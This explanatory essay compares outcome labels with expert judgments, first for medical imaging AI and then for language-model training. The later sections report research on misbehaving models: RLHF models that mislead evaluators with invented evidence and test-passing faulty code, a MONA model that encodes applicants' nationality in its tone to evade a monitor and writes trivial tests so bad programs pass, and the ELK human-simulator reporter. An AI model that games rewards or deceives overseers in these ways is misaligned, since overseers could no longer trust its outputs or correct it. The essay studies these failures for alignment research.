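Suppose a model detects a lung disease from an unfamiliar texture. The texture could be early damage that radiologists overlook, or it could come from the portable X-ray machines that many hospitals use for their sickest patients. Masking could locate the texture, and edits could confirm that the model uses it, but the model could work well at ten hospitals in either case. *Which Modality Decides?* (2026) concludes that edits help people inspect a model but do not certify that it is correct, and that common shortcuts may go unnoticed.

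To tell the two explanations apart, researchers need cases where the explanations predict different results. They could X-ray the same patients on a portable and a fixed machine on the same day. If the texture appears only in the portable machine's images, it isn't lung damage. Using X-rays taken before anyone suspected the disease would rule out traces of treatment, including drains.

Comparing the two sides of a patient's body is useful for auditing models of breast, knee or eye disease. Age, sex, income and hospital are the same for both sides, so a model that can pick out the diseased side must be using something else. That cue could still be a trace of medical care, such as a biopsy scar, unless the images predate the diagnosis. Testing the knee pain model on people with one painful knee would rule out most of the patient traits that might explain its predictions.

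The strongest evidence would come from identifying the sign and confirming it by other means. If the texture is caused by damage, tissue from that part of the lung should look abnormal under a microscope, and the texture should fade if treatment repairs the damage. Radiologists might then learn to recognise the texture in new X-rays and so check the model's answers for individual patients.

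## Whether experts can catch a model's errors

Hospitals start using models long before anyone has identified the signs they rely on. The usual safeguard is a doctor who reviews each prediction and may overrule it. How well this works depends on what it means when the doctor and the model disagree.

When experts can check a label, a careful expert who disagrees with the model has direct evidence of an error. A 2025 reader study of children with brittle bones, *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children*, found 86 occasions on which at least five radiologists contradicted the model. The radiologists were right on 76 of them (88%), and on 52 of those 76 the model had missed a fracture. Few hospitals could ask five radiologists about every X-ray, but even one radiologist can point to a fracture.

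When a model trained on outcomes detects something experts overlook, it disagrees with them. Its disagreements with experts therefore include its most valuable answers as well as its mistakes.

Suppose a model is right in 90% of cases and a radiologist in 80%, and their errors are unrelated. Among 1,000 patients, both are right for about 720 and both are wrong for about 20. They disagree on the other 260, and the model is right for about 180 of these. The number of correct diagnoses depends on how the radiologist settles the disagreements.

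| What the radiologist does about disagreements | Correct diagnoses out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Always keeps the original verdict | 800 |
| Looks again and chooses correctly half the time | 850 |
| Always accepts the model's answer | 900 |
| Looks again and chooses correctly 90% of the time | 954 |

The last row is realistic if the model points to a visible lesion that the radiologist skimmed past. But if the model uses a pattern that radiologists can't see, the radiologist will still see nothing wrong on a second look. A radiologist who then overrules the model gets 100 more diagnoses wrong than the model would have alone. Accepting every answer avoids these extra errors, but then nobody is checking the model.

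*External Validation of an Upgraded AI Model for Screening Ileocolic Intussusception*, a 2025 study, tested a model for detecting a condition in which one part of a child's bowel slides into the next. The model detected 81.7% of cases from X-rays, while three radiologists detected 49.7% on their own and 47.6% with its help. The radiologists' specificity rose from 77.1% to 93.0% with the model, so they apparently used it to withdraw false alarms but rarely acted on its correct warnings. Doctors usually confirm this condition by ultrasound because X-rays show it poorly, which may be why the radiologists found the warnings hard to believe. The study tested only one model, so it can't show whether different training labels would have changed their response.

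### How radiologists weigh a prediction

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) studied how much weight experts give to a model. They recruited 227 professional radiologists to read chest X-rays from a pool of 324 patients. The radiologists saw the X-ray alone, with the model's predictions, with the patient's clinical history, or with both. Some read the same patients' X-rays under all four conditions, at least two weeks apart.

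The model, CheXpert, was trained on 224,316 X-rays with labels that a program extracted from radiologists' reports. The reference standard was the average opinion of five chest specialists. Both the labels and the reference standard were expert judgments, so the experiment does not compare types of label.

The model had an AUC of 0.85, higher than that of 78% of the radiologists. An ideal combination of a radiologist's reading and the model's prediction would have reached 0.88. When radiologists saw the predictions, their estimates moved 18% closer to the model's, but their average accuracy did not improve. Seeing the clinical history reduced their average error by 4%.

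Agarwal and colleagues explain this result by estimating how radiologists update their beliefs:

new log-odds = 0.88 × (log-odds from own reading) + 0.26 × (log of the factor by which the prediction shifts the odds)

An ideal reader with two independent pieces of evidence would give each a weight of 1. Suppose a radiologist thinks there is a 20% chance of disease, and the model's prediction is strong enough to multiply the odds by 16. The ideal reader would raise the probability to 80%, but with the estimated weights, the radiologist raises it only to 38%.

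The radiologists also treated the model's prediction as independent evidence, although it was based on the same X-ray they had read. This can move an estimate in the wrong direction. Suppose 10% of patients have a disease, and the model gives a 30% chance to a patient whose X-ray shows a hazy patch. If the model usually gives such patients 60%, its prediction should slightly lower the estimate of a radiologist who has already noticed the patch. A radiologist who treats the prediction as independent evidence would raise the estimate instead, because 30% is above the 10% average.

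Agarwal and colleagues sorted the readings by the effect this second mistake should have. They measured error as the distance between the radiologist's probability and the panel's yes-or-no verdict, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Expected effect of ignoring the overlap | Share of readings | Change in error with the model |
|---|---|---|
| Moves the estimate in the right direction, without going too far | 25.1% | −0.095 |
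| Moves it in the right direction, possibly too far | 52.4% | +0.032 |
| Moves it in the wrong direction | 22.5% | +0.042 |

The gains and losses nearly cancelled out, so the average did not change. The predictions helped when the model assigned a disease a very low probability and did harm when the probability was intermediate. The best division of labour gave most cases either to the model alone or to a radiologist who did not see its prediction.

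*Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) also finds that people give AI advice too little weight, in an experiment where the advice came in words instead of probabilities. Its estimates suggest that people rely on the advice more when they believe the AI is accurate and less when they are confident in their own view. Confidence is a poor guide when a model detects signs that experts overlook, because an expert can be very confident about an image that looks clear.

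Experts may struggle to judge a model's reasons even when it learned from experts' reports. In *Comparative Advantage of Humans vs AI in the Long Tail*, Agarwal, Huang and colleagues compared the same radiologists with CheXzero, a model that learned from X-rays paired with reports, on 79 kinds of finding. How well the radiologists did on a finding was only weakly related to how well CheXzero did, which suggests that they use different features of the image. However, the radiologists' scores varied little from one finding to another, which would weaken the relation even if they used the same features.

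### Deliberately biased models

In the Agarwal experiment, the model was better than most of its users. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested what happens when a model is clearly wrong. They asked 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants to judge whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease had caused each patient's breathing failure. The clinicians saw each patient's symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and chest X-ray.

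Each clinician first judged two cases without a model. They then judged six more with predictions, three from a standard model and three from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased. One biased model, for example, predicted pneumonia whenever the patient was 80 or older. Half of the clinicians also saw heat maps showing which areas of the X-ray the model had used.

| | Change from the baseline accuracy of 73.0% |
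|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points |
| Standard model with heat maps | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with heat maps | −9.1 points |

The heat maps made no statistically significant difference to the harm from biased models. The confidence interval runs from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better, so a useful benefit is still possible. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the maps highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. To catch the error, clinicians would have had to notice this and realise that bone density has nothing to do with pneumonia.

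A biased prediction lowered accuracy about four times as much as a standard one raised it. Assistance without heat maps would therefore lower accuracy overall if more than about one in five predictions were biased in this way.

The researchers chose the biases themselves, so the experiment tests how clinicians respond to a shortcut, not which labels produce one. In the team's earlier work on heart failure, clinicians supplied the training labels. The experiment's results are discouraging for oversight of any kind of model, because the participating clinicians had plenty of other information about each patient and still followed bad advice.

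The same person can underweight good predictions and follow bad ones. For example, a radiologist who gives every prediction a moderate weight will benefit too little from the good ones and be misled too much by the bad ones. To avoid both mistakes, the radiologist has to know which predictions to trust.

### Second readers and routine care

Newer studies suggest that experts recognise some kinds of error much better than others. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026), four radiologists reviewed mammograms that another radiologist or a commercial model had already marked. The model had learned to outline suspicious areas according to radiologists' standard categories, so experts could check its training labels. The reference standard was pathology for cancers and two years of normal follow-up for healthy women.

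Final decisions were correct for 80.8% of breasts when the model read first and 85.0% when a radiologist did, mainly because the model raised more false alarms. Second readers caught many of these false alarms. The odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high after a wrong first reading by the model as after one by a radiologist. Telling second readers whether the model or a radiologist had read first raised the share of errors they corrected from 13.6% to 19.1%.

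The second readers corrected 63% of the model's false alarms about large calcium deposits, 46% of those about tiny deposits and only 21% of those about harmless masses. Large deposits are usually easy to recognise as harmless, whereas a harmless mass can look like cancer. The second readers also dismissed 13 of the model's correct findings. The study used one model, so it does not compare label types.

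In *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026) followed 389 radiologists at a large US health system over several years of ordinary work with a model that detects blood clots in the lungs on CT scans. The model was trained on more than 15,000 scans annotated by experts. It showed radiologists the suspicious area, so they could check most of its warnings by looking.

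Radiologists agreed with 97% of the model's negative results and 84% of its positive ones. In the first year they rejected 30% of the scans it flagged, but by the second year only 12%. They may have learned that the flags were reliable, or they may have stopped checking them carefully. If 20% of the flags were false, rejecting 30% would mean dismissing some real clots, while rejecting 12% would mean accepting some false flags. The rate of disagreement can't show which is happening without a separate record of who was right.

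Relying on a model might also make experts worse at checking it. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reviews a study of doctors who had routinely used AI during colonoscopy. They found a precancerous growth in 28.4% of their unassisted examinations before the AI was introduced and in 22.4% afterwards. The study compared two periods instead of randomising doctors, so something else that changed between the periods may explain the drop.

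None of these studies varied the training label while keeping everything else the same. A direct test would show the same readers predictions from two matched models, such as the two mole models, one trained on dermatologists' verdicts and the other on biopsy results. Researchers could then use biopsies to determine how often the readers overruled each model when it was right. If the theory is correct, readers would do this more often with the biopsy-trained model, but nobody seems to have measured it.

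### Cancers found between screenings

If experts can't judge individual predictions, a health service can still check whether patients do better when doctors use the model. The Swedish MASAI trial did this for breast screening, using Transpara, a commercial system developed with more than 200,000 examinations. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues report in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* that biopsy results supplied the labels for more than 10,000 cancers. Some of the marked areas the system learned from were in earlier mammograms where radiologists had missed a visible cancer.

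In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the AI group, the system scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The system also marked suspicious areas on higher-scoring images. Radiologists had instructions to call back women in the top 1% of scores unless the result was an obvious false alarm. For these women, a radiologist needed a visible reason to overrule the system but not to follow it, which reversed the usual burden of proof.

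Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report the final results for about 106,000 women.

| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cancers detected at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Cancers between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

An interval cancer is one that doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled one. The AI group had 12% fewer interval cancers, but the difference was not statistically significant (the confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more). The researchers had decided in advance to accept the new procedure if it led to at most 20% more, so it passed narrowly. It also reduced the number of readings by 44%, according to the trial's interim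 report.

Interval cancers are a fairly independent check because they are usually found through symptoms, regardless of the mammogram's score. A cancer found at screening enters the records only if someone called the woman back, which is how verification bias arises. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, a January 2026 study from Norway, compared a newer version of the software with an older one. The newer version gave its top score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, and the older version to 87.1%. For interval cancers, the figures were 44.5% and 45.0%. The newer version was better at flagging cancers that radiologists were already finding, but no better at flagging those they had missed.

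The increase in sensitivity in the Swedish trial also needs careful interpretation, because screening with AI found 76 more cancers than screening without it, but only 11 fewer appeared later. According to ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026), screening detected 338 of 420 known cancers in the AI group and 262 of 355 in the control group, leaving 82 and 93 that appeared later.

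Randomisation should have given the two groups about the same number of tumours. Chance may explain some of the extra cancers. Others would probably have surfaced anyway after the two years, and some might never have made anyone ill. Finding tumours of this last kind is called overdiagnosis. Sánchez points out that the trial measured neither overdiagnosis nor deaths from breast cancer.

The trial is still the best evidence here that a model trained on outcomes can help doctors even if they don't understand every prediction. But it compared two complete procedures, so it can't show how much of the benefit came from the labels.

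### Delay, rare events and treatment

The first women entered the Swedish trial in April 2021, and the final results appeared in January 2026. Developers can release updates much faster than interval cancers develop, and by the time the results appeared, the software had a newer version that the trial had not tested.

Rare outcomes make the problem worse. With rates as low as those in the trial, a study would need roughly 600,000 women in each group to have an 80% chance of confirming a 12% reduction. A clinic screening 10,000 women would expect about 16 interval cancers with AI and 18 without, a difference far too small to notice.

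A later cancer is also weak evidence that the model or the radiologist made a mistake in that woman's case. In retrospective studies, only about 20–30% of interval cancers showed highly suspicious signs on the previous mammogram. To separate missed cancers from invisible ones, Lång, Hofvind and colleagues (2021), in *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?*, had two radiologists re-examine the earlier mammograms of 429 women with interval cancers. The radiologists classified each mammogram by whether the cancer had been visible and checked whether the AI had marked the right place. But this method relies on expert judgment again, and a mammogram that looks clear to both radiologists may still contain a sign that neither recognises.

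Treatment causes a different problem because it can prevent the outcome that would have confirmed the prediction. Suppose a model correctly predicts that 1,000 patients each have a 20% risk of stroke without treatment, and doctors give all of them a drug that halves the risk. About 100 patients have a stroke instead of 200, so the prediction looks twice as high as it should be. A new model trained on these records would predict a 10% risk for similar patients. If doctors then reserved the drug for patients with a predicted risk above 15%, those similar patients would go untreated, and about 200 in every 1,000 would have a stroke.

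The study of lung clots contains a real example of this ambiguity. Sometimes a radiologist diagnosed a clot that the model had not detected, and the patient had a second scan within 30 days. In 54% of these cases, the radiologist and the model agreed that the second scan showed no clot. The radiologist may have been wrong the first time, or the clot may have dissolved with treatment. Only 3.8% of patients had a second scan, and they were probably not typical of the rest.

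Recording who received treatment helps, but comparing treated with untreated patients is unreliable when doctors choose whom to treat. Allocating treatment at random solves this problem because the untreated group shows what happens without treatment. Randomizing is ethical only while doctors are unsure whether the treatment helps. Once they know that a drug prevents strokes, they can't withhold it from high-risk patients to find out whether a model is still accurate.

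### Models of future cancer risk

Models that predict future cancer from an image that looks clear today have all these difficulties. A radiologist can't confirm or reject a five-year risk of 4% by looking at a mammogram. Following one woman for five years doesn't show whether the estimate was right either, because even if it was, 96 out of 100 women with that risk will stay free of cancer.

A high score could mean that a small tumour is already present, that the breast tissue is a type in which tumours often develop, or that the image shows a trace of the woman's medical history, such as a biopsy scar. The first possibility is the easiest to check. *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening* describes ScreenTrustMRI, a randomised trial for women whose AI scores were in the top 6.9% even though radiologists had read their mammograms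 as clear. Only one of the two groups received an MRI scan.

An MRI scan can reveal an overlooked tumour within weeks instead of years. The trial's group without MRI shows how often high-scoring women develop cancer when nobody acts on the score. The main outcome is advanced breast cancer within 27 months, so the trial can also show whether acting on the score helps. It can't show how many cancers occur among women with low scores, because they did not take part. A clear MRI scan also doesn't prove that a high score was wrong, since a tumour may develop later.

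Tests of risk models on past records have been encouraging. Researchers tested Mirai, a model developed at MIT, on mammograms from seven hospitals in five countries. Its concordance, a version of the AUC for events that happen over time, was between 0.75 and 0.84. In 2025 the FDA authorised Clairity Breast, which estimates a woman's five-year risk of breast cancer from a routine mammogram. These developments suggest that the predictions are informative, but a model can rank women by risk without improving their health.

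Old records are useful for testing the model because nobody had acted on its scores when the cancers occurred. Once clinics use the model, treatment and screening based on its scores can change how many cancers are recorded. Among 1,000 women with a true five-year risk of 4%, about 40 would normally develop cancer. If they all took a preventive drug that halved the risk, about 20 would. If they had extra MRI scans instead, doctors might record 50 cancers, because the scans would find some tumours earlier and others that would never have caused symptoms. A correct prediction of 4% would seem too high in the first case and too low in the second.

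### Whether proven accuracy can replace explanation

Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, because they could see that it helped patients. By the same reasoning, if a model improves patients' health in a good trial, its predictions don't need an explanation. A trial also tests how doctors use the model in practice, including how often they wrongly overrule it. Requiring an explanation that experts can verify would exclude many of the predictions for which outcome labels are most useful.

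Current explanations have also done little to help people catch errors. The heat maps in the Jabbour experiment did not protect clinicians from biased models. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with a model's predictions, and 88.5% with both predictions and heat maps. The last increase was not statistically significant.

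The argument for explanation begins with a weakness in the comparison with aspirin. A tablet contains the same chemical in every hospital, whereas a model's accuracy can depend on the scanner, the patients and how staff take the images. The Swedish trial took place in one country with one type of mammography machine. A model that detects collapsed lungs from the chest drains used to treat them could also do well in a trial if most of the patients had already received treatment.

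A model can also be inaccurate without anyone noticing. Sánchez describes a model for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that hospitals were already using when outside researchers measured its AUC at 0.63. Doctors who know which sign a model uses can predict where it will fail and recognise some failures in individual patients, but they can't do either from a trial's average result alone.

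Much of the dispute is about two things that people call explanations. One is a heat map, which shows where a model's answer came from, but the evidence that heat maps help doctors detect errors is weak. The other is a sign that researchers have identified and confirmed in tissue, which would be far more useful, but nobody can produce one on demand for every model.

How much explanation a model needs should therefore depend on how quickly reliable results arrive. If laboratory results arrive every week, a hospital can notice that a model has become less accurate before the errors affect many patients, even if nobody knows which cues the model uses. A clinic that uses a model to predict five-year cancer risk always relies on evidence about earlier patients, and often about an earlier version of the software. Until researchers understand what such a model detects, the clinic has good reason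 to limit how it acts on a high score, for example by offering an extra scan but not preventive surgery.

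## Language models trained on outcomes and on human judgments

Users can ask a language model, but not a mammography model, to explain its answer. How much the explanation helps users find errors depends partly on what developers rewarded during training. In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, a person or a program scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely.

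| Task | Source of the score | Counterpart in medicine |
|---|---|---|
| Solving a mathematics problem | Whether the final answer is right | A finding that the image fully determines |
| Forecasting an event | Whether the event happened | A biopsy result or a later illness |
| Answering a user | Whether a person approves of the answer | A radiologist's verdict |

AI researchers usually call training on outcomes "outcome supervision", but they also use the term for training on answers to mathematics problems. Those answers follow from the questions, so experts can check them. Only forecasting has labels like the outcome labels in medicine. The question "Will the central bank cut interest rates in March?" does not contain its answer, just as a scan does not show a fracture that happens five years later.

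The lessons about ideal predictors also apply to language models. A shortcut can improve a forecast, but it cannot improve a solution that is already correct. A model trained on people's approval learns their systematic errors.

A language model trained on approval can also get better labels by being more persuasive without being more correct, because it writes the text that people judge. The radiologist's verdict doesn't have this weakness, because an image classifier can't change the X-ray that the radiologist labels.

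### Rewarding answers and rewarding steps

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022), from DeepMind, was the first thorough comparison of rewards for final answers and for reasoning. It used GSM8K, a collection of school word problems. One version of the model generated many solutions to each problem and trained on those that reached the right number. Another learned to imitate complete solutions written by people.

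The researchers counted wrong final answers. They also had people check solutions with the right answer for faulty steps, using 200 problems per model. Some versions used a reward model, a second model that scores solutions so that the best one can be chosen.

| Training | Wrong final answer | Faulty step despite a right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Final answers | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human-written solutions | 22.3% | 11.4% |
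| Final answers, plus a reward model trained on answers | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Human-written solutions, plus a reward model trained on answers | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Human-written solutions, plus a reward model trained on steps | 14.1% | 3.5% |

Training on final answers produced nearly as many correct answers with far less labelling, but the reasoning was worse. One solution reached the correct number of face masks using the sentence "Tyrion goes out 6 face masks every day". The figures for faulty steps are rough because raters often disagreed. The 19.8% figure would be 7.9% if a step counted as faulty only when both raters objected, and 31.7% if one objection were enough.

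The reward model trained only on final answers learned something closer to checking the reasoning. Its scores agreed with people's labels for individual steps 85% of the time, but with its own training labels only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a correct step was easier for the model than working out the answer. They warn that this may be specific to mathematics, where a wrong step seldom leads to the right number. In medicine, a model can reach the right COVID-19 diagnosis from a text marker, so there is less reason to expect outcome labels to teach sound reasoning.

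OpenAI researchers then ran a larger comparison on harder problems. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, collected about 800,000 human labels for steps in 75,000 solutions. Their reward model estimated the probability that each step was correct and multiplied these probabilities to score the solution. A solution with ten steps, each rated 98% likely to be correct, scores 0.82, but the score falls to 0.08 if one of those steps is rated at 10%.

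"Let's Verify Step by Step" used these scores only to pick the best of many solutions to each problem, not to train the model that wrote them. The step-trained reward model picked a correct solution for 78.2% of 500 test problems. The answer-trained reward model was only slightly better than taking the most common answer. On 234 questions from newer science and mathematics exams, the step-trained reward model got 72.9% right, the answer-trained one got 63.8%, and taking the most common answer got 61.3%.

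However, the two reward models were trained on different data. The answer-trained model had about ten times as much, while the step-trained model learned from solutions the researchers had picked for being convincing but wrong. Lightman and colleagues therefore ran a smaller experiment with their best reward model instead of human labellers. It labelled the same solutions either step by step or with a single verdict on the whole solution. A third set of labels recorded only whether the final answer was right.

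Step labels worked best at every dataset size. A single verdict on the whole solution also worked noticeably better than checking the final number, even though both give one label per solution. Checking the number rewards solutions that are right by luck, so a correct number is only a proxy for the sound solution the researchers wanted. Step labels also show where the mistake is. The earlier study probably found a near tie because it had few step labels, fewer than 10,000.

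These results favour expert-checkable labels, but they come from a field where experts can check every step. Later researchers have tried to produce step labels with fewer people. According to *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), some now train step checkers with formal verification tools. When a model acts as an agent, it is often unclear whether a single action was correct, so researchers estimate the action's step label from the eventual outcome.

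Using a reward model to train the writer is also riskier than using it to choose among finished solutions. *VeriGate* (2026) warns that models trained directly against step checkers can exploit the checkers' flaws and score higher without reasoning better.

### Correct solutions that people struggle to check

A model rewarded only for correct answers has no incentive to keep its working readable. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI trained a model from the GPT-4 family on school mathematics, rewarding it using a program that checked only the final answer (*Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*). Its accuracy rose, but it began to solve each problem several ways within one solution, and late in training much of the text was unintelligible.

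The researchers gave solutions from different stages of training to human contractors, who had 45 seconds to judge whether each one was correct. The contractors judged solutions from before this training reliably. They were slower and less accurate on later solutions, especially for problems that the model could not reliably solve, where checking was most needed.

To prevent this, the researchers trained the model, which they call the prover, against a much smaller model, the verifier. They wanted the pair to meet two conditions:

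- Completeness: the prover's solutions are correct, and the verifier accepts them.
- Soundness: the verifier rejects every incorrect solution that any similar prover could write.

In each round, the verifier learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. The prover was then told to be either "helpful", which earned it rewards for correct, convincing solutions, or "sneaky", which earned it rewards for incorrect, convincing ones. The sneaky solutions went into the verifier's training data for the next round.

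By the end of training, contractors could judge the helpful solutions as well as those from before it, and the model solved substantially more problems than it had at the start. It still solved fewer than the version trained only for correctness, a gap that Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax. The method also needed a verifier of the right size. Training was unstable when the verifier had a ten-thousandth of the prover's computing power, and a verifier as large as the prover did not become harder to fool.

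*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) splits the work between two models. One is trained only to solve problems correctly, and the other translates its solutions into a form that a weaker model can check. The paper reports stable training without the legibility tax.

A translator can do this because a correct mathematical answer can be derived from the question, whereas a mole's biopsy result can't be derived from its photograph, or next month's election result from today's news. A model can explain its forecast more clearly, but even a perfectly clear explanation can't establish that the event will happen.

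### Training on approval

Many chatbots are trained partly with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate answers, a reward model learns to predict the ratings, and the chatbot is trained to give answers with higher predicted ratings. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether RLHF makes answers better or only more convincing.

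One task was to answer a question about a long passage and argue for the answer, and the other was to write a program. The researchers showed 250 problems per task to people who did not know whether an answer was written before or after the training. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes for each reading question, and ten students with programming experience had ten minutes for each program.

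| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of similar answers | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general chatbot preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three cases. The trained models argued more consistently for wrong answers and invented more plausible evidence. Their faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test the evaluators wrote. One program passed all of the evaluator's tests but only 26.8% of the full set. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the full set but failed the evaluator's first test.

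The evaluators had not become careless. They used the full three minutes on the reading questions in both conditions and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs. More time might have helped them. Both models were small by current standards, so the effect could be larger or smaller today.

Wen and colleagues had too few human ratings for the programming task, so they automatically rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests. They chose easy tests because they had seen that people mostly wrote easy tests themselves. Training on an automatic check can therefore also produce misleading answers, if the check misses the same errors as the people who later inspect the work.

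In another experiment, the researchers rewarded correctness instead of approval, using the full set of tests for programs and the accepted answer for reading questions. Correctness improved, and the share of wrong answers that people accepted rose much less than under the approval-based rewards. The reading model's arguments were generally unconvincing because its reward did not depend on them, and evaluators often chose "not sure".

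This experiment suggests that better labels help, but it doesn't compare judgments with outcomes. Three to five people with no time limit decided the accepted answers to the reading questions, so both rewards came from human readers and differed in how carefully those people had read.

### Predicting what people would believe

Even careful readers can make systematic errors. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021), Christiano, Cotra and Xu of the non-profit Alignment Research Center argue that training on human judgments may teach a model to predict what people would believe instead of what is true.

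"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" describes an imaginary vault that holds a diamond. An AI system has learned to predict what the vault's camera will record after any sequence of actions. If a thief takes the diamond and leaves a picture of it in front of the lens, the footage will look normal. The system may need to represent the theft to predict the footage, so it could contain latent knowledge, which here means information about the real diamond that nobody can see on the screen.

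The developers train a "reporter", which reads the system's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond in the vault?" They have labels only for cases that people feel able to judge. One possible reporter, the direct translator, would report what the system represents about the diamond. Another, the human simulator, would give the answer that a person watching the footage would give. The two reporters agree whenever people are right.

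Suppose people label 1,000 cases and a trick with the camera fools them in 20. The human simulator matches all 1,000 labels, while the direct translator matches only 980. Training therefore favours the simulator, just as scoring against an expert's verdicts favoured the copy of the expert in the earlier example. If the developers find the 20 mistakes and discard those cases, both reporters match all 980 remaining labels, so they score the same.

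Outcome labels can distinguish the direct translator from the human simulator. If someone opens the vault after each case and records whether the diamond is there, the direct translator matches all 1,000 labels and the human simulator matches only 980. This works only if the data include cases in which the footage misleads people, because the two give the same answer on ordinary days when the diamond is in its place.

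Even then, the labels would also fit a third reporter, which predicts what a person would conclude after opening the vault. This reporter gives the same answers as the direct translator until a thief leaves a convincing fake. Outcome labels therefore avoid the original problem only to the extent that the reference standard can be trusted. Camera footage is itself an outcome label for a system that predicts it, so an outcome label can still mislead when someone can tamper with the measurement.

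This matters less for a model that reads biopsied moles, because the model can't influence the pathologist. It matters more for an AI agent whose actions could affect the sensor, the test or the person who supplies the label. For some questions, such as whether a plan is safe, people may also have to decide before any trustworthy result arrives.

The argument is a thought experiment, so it does not establish which reporter would result from training. One way to investigate is to use a probe, a small classifier, to look for signs of truth in a model's internal activity. Wen and colleagues tried a probe that detected bad programs almost perfectly (an AUC of 99.3%) when the programs came from a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code. The probe did little better than chance on programs from their own approval-trained model. It may have missed the relevant information,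 or the model may not have represented that its programs were wrong.

### Feedback after the consequences

If people's approval is unreliable because they give it too early, developers can ask for it later. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *RLHS* with a shopping chatbot. A customer needs a product with a particular feature, such as a television with 8K resolution. The chatbot can see the features of three products, but the customer has to ask the chatbot about them.

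If none of the televisions has 8K resolution, a chatbot that falsely promises it may still get a high rating at the end of the conversation, because the rating depends on what the customer expects to happen. The promise no longer helps once the customer finds out what the television can do, so the researchers simulated the purchase and its result before collecting the feedback.

The researchers trained one version on immediate feedback and another on feedback with hindsight. A language model played the customer while both versions were trained, but 200 people took part in the final test. The researchers scored a purchase that lacked the required feature as −1 and no purchase as 0. For a suitable purchase, the score was the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid.

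| Average result with human customers | Immediate feedback | Feedback with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the result, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the result, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value of the decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first row would have given no reason to prefer the second version. The experiment is good evidence that the timing of feedback matters, although it used a simple shop where a purchase either meets the requirement or doesn't. Its feedback also had a gap like the one left by biopsying only suspicious moles. In the test with people, customers who bought nothing learned nothing more, so they could not tell whether the chatbot had talked them out of a good purchase.

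Researchers at Google DeepMind take nearly the opposite approach. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, point out that a model rewarded for eventual results can learn a sequence of steps that earns a high score in a way its developers would reject. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits each step with the rewards that follow it:

ordinary training: reward now + expected later rewards

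MONA: reward now + overseer's estimate of the step's future usefulness

The overseer, a person or another model, judges whether the step looks like a good idea and never sees what it led to. A step therefore gets no extra reward for setting up a trick that succeeds later.

In one experiment, a model rewrote loan applications to leave out the applicant's nationality, then decided on each loan using the rewritten text. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the "correct" decision every time, while the applicant's finances predicted it only 70% of the time.

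With ordinary training, the model learned to signal the applicant's nationality through its tone. It described the same finances favourably for a Welsh applicant and doubtfully for an English one, and its decisions matched those descriptions. When the researchers changed only the nationality, its performance fell sharply. The MONA version performed about as well as possible without using nationality. As with the two hospitals, training on the outcome rewarded the model for using a cue because it predicted the label, and a rule against mentioning the cue did not remove that incentive.

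In a second experiment, the model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. With ordinary training, it wrote tests so simple that bad programs passed them. With MONA, it earned a lower measured reward but wrote programs that did better on proper tests.

When the researchers made the approval depend on outcomes again, the model soon went back to hiding nationality in its tone. They had given each rewritten loan application to a fixed copy of the decision-making model and based the approval on its decision. Farquhar and colleagues present this as a specific danger of hindsight feedback, including the kind that Liang and colleagues propose.

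The two experiments differ in what the outcome measured. In the shop, a high score meant that the customer had bought something suitable, as the researchers wanted, but in the loan data it required using nationality, which they did not want. Neither hindsight nor MONA can replace the other. Hindsight corrects a customer's false expectations but not a badly chosen outcome. MONA has the opposite weakness, because a single persuasive step can still win undeserved approval, the problem Wen and colleagues measured.

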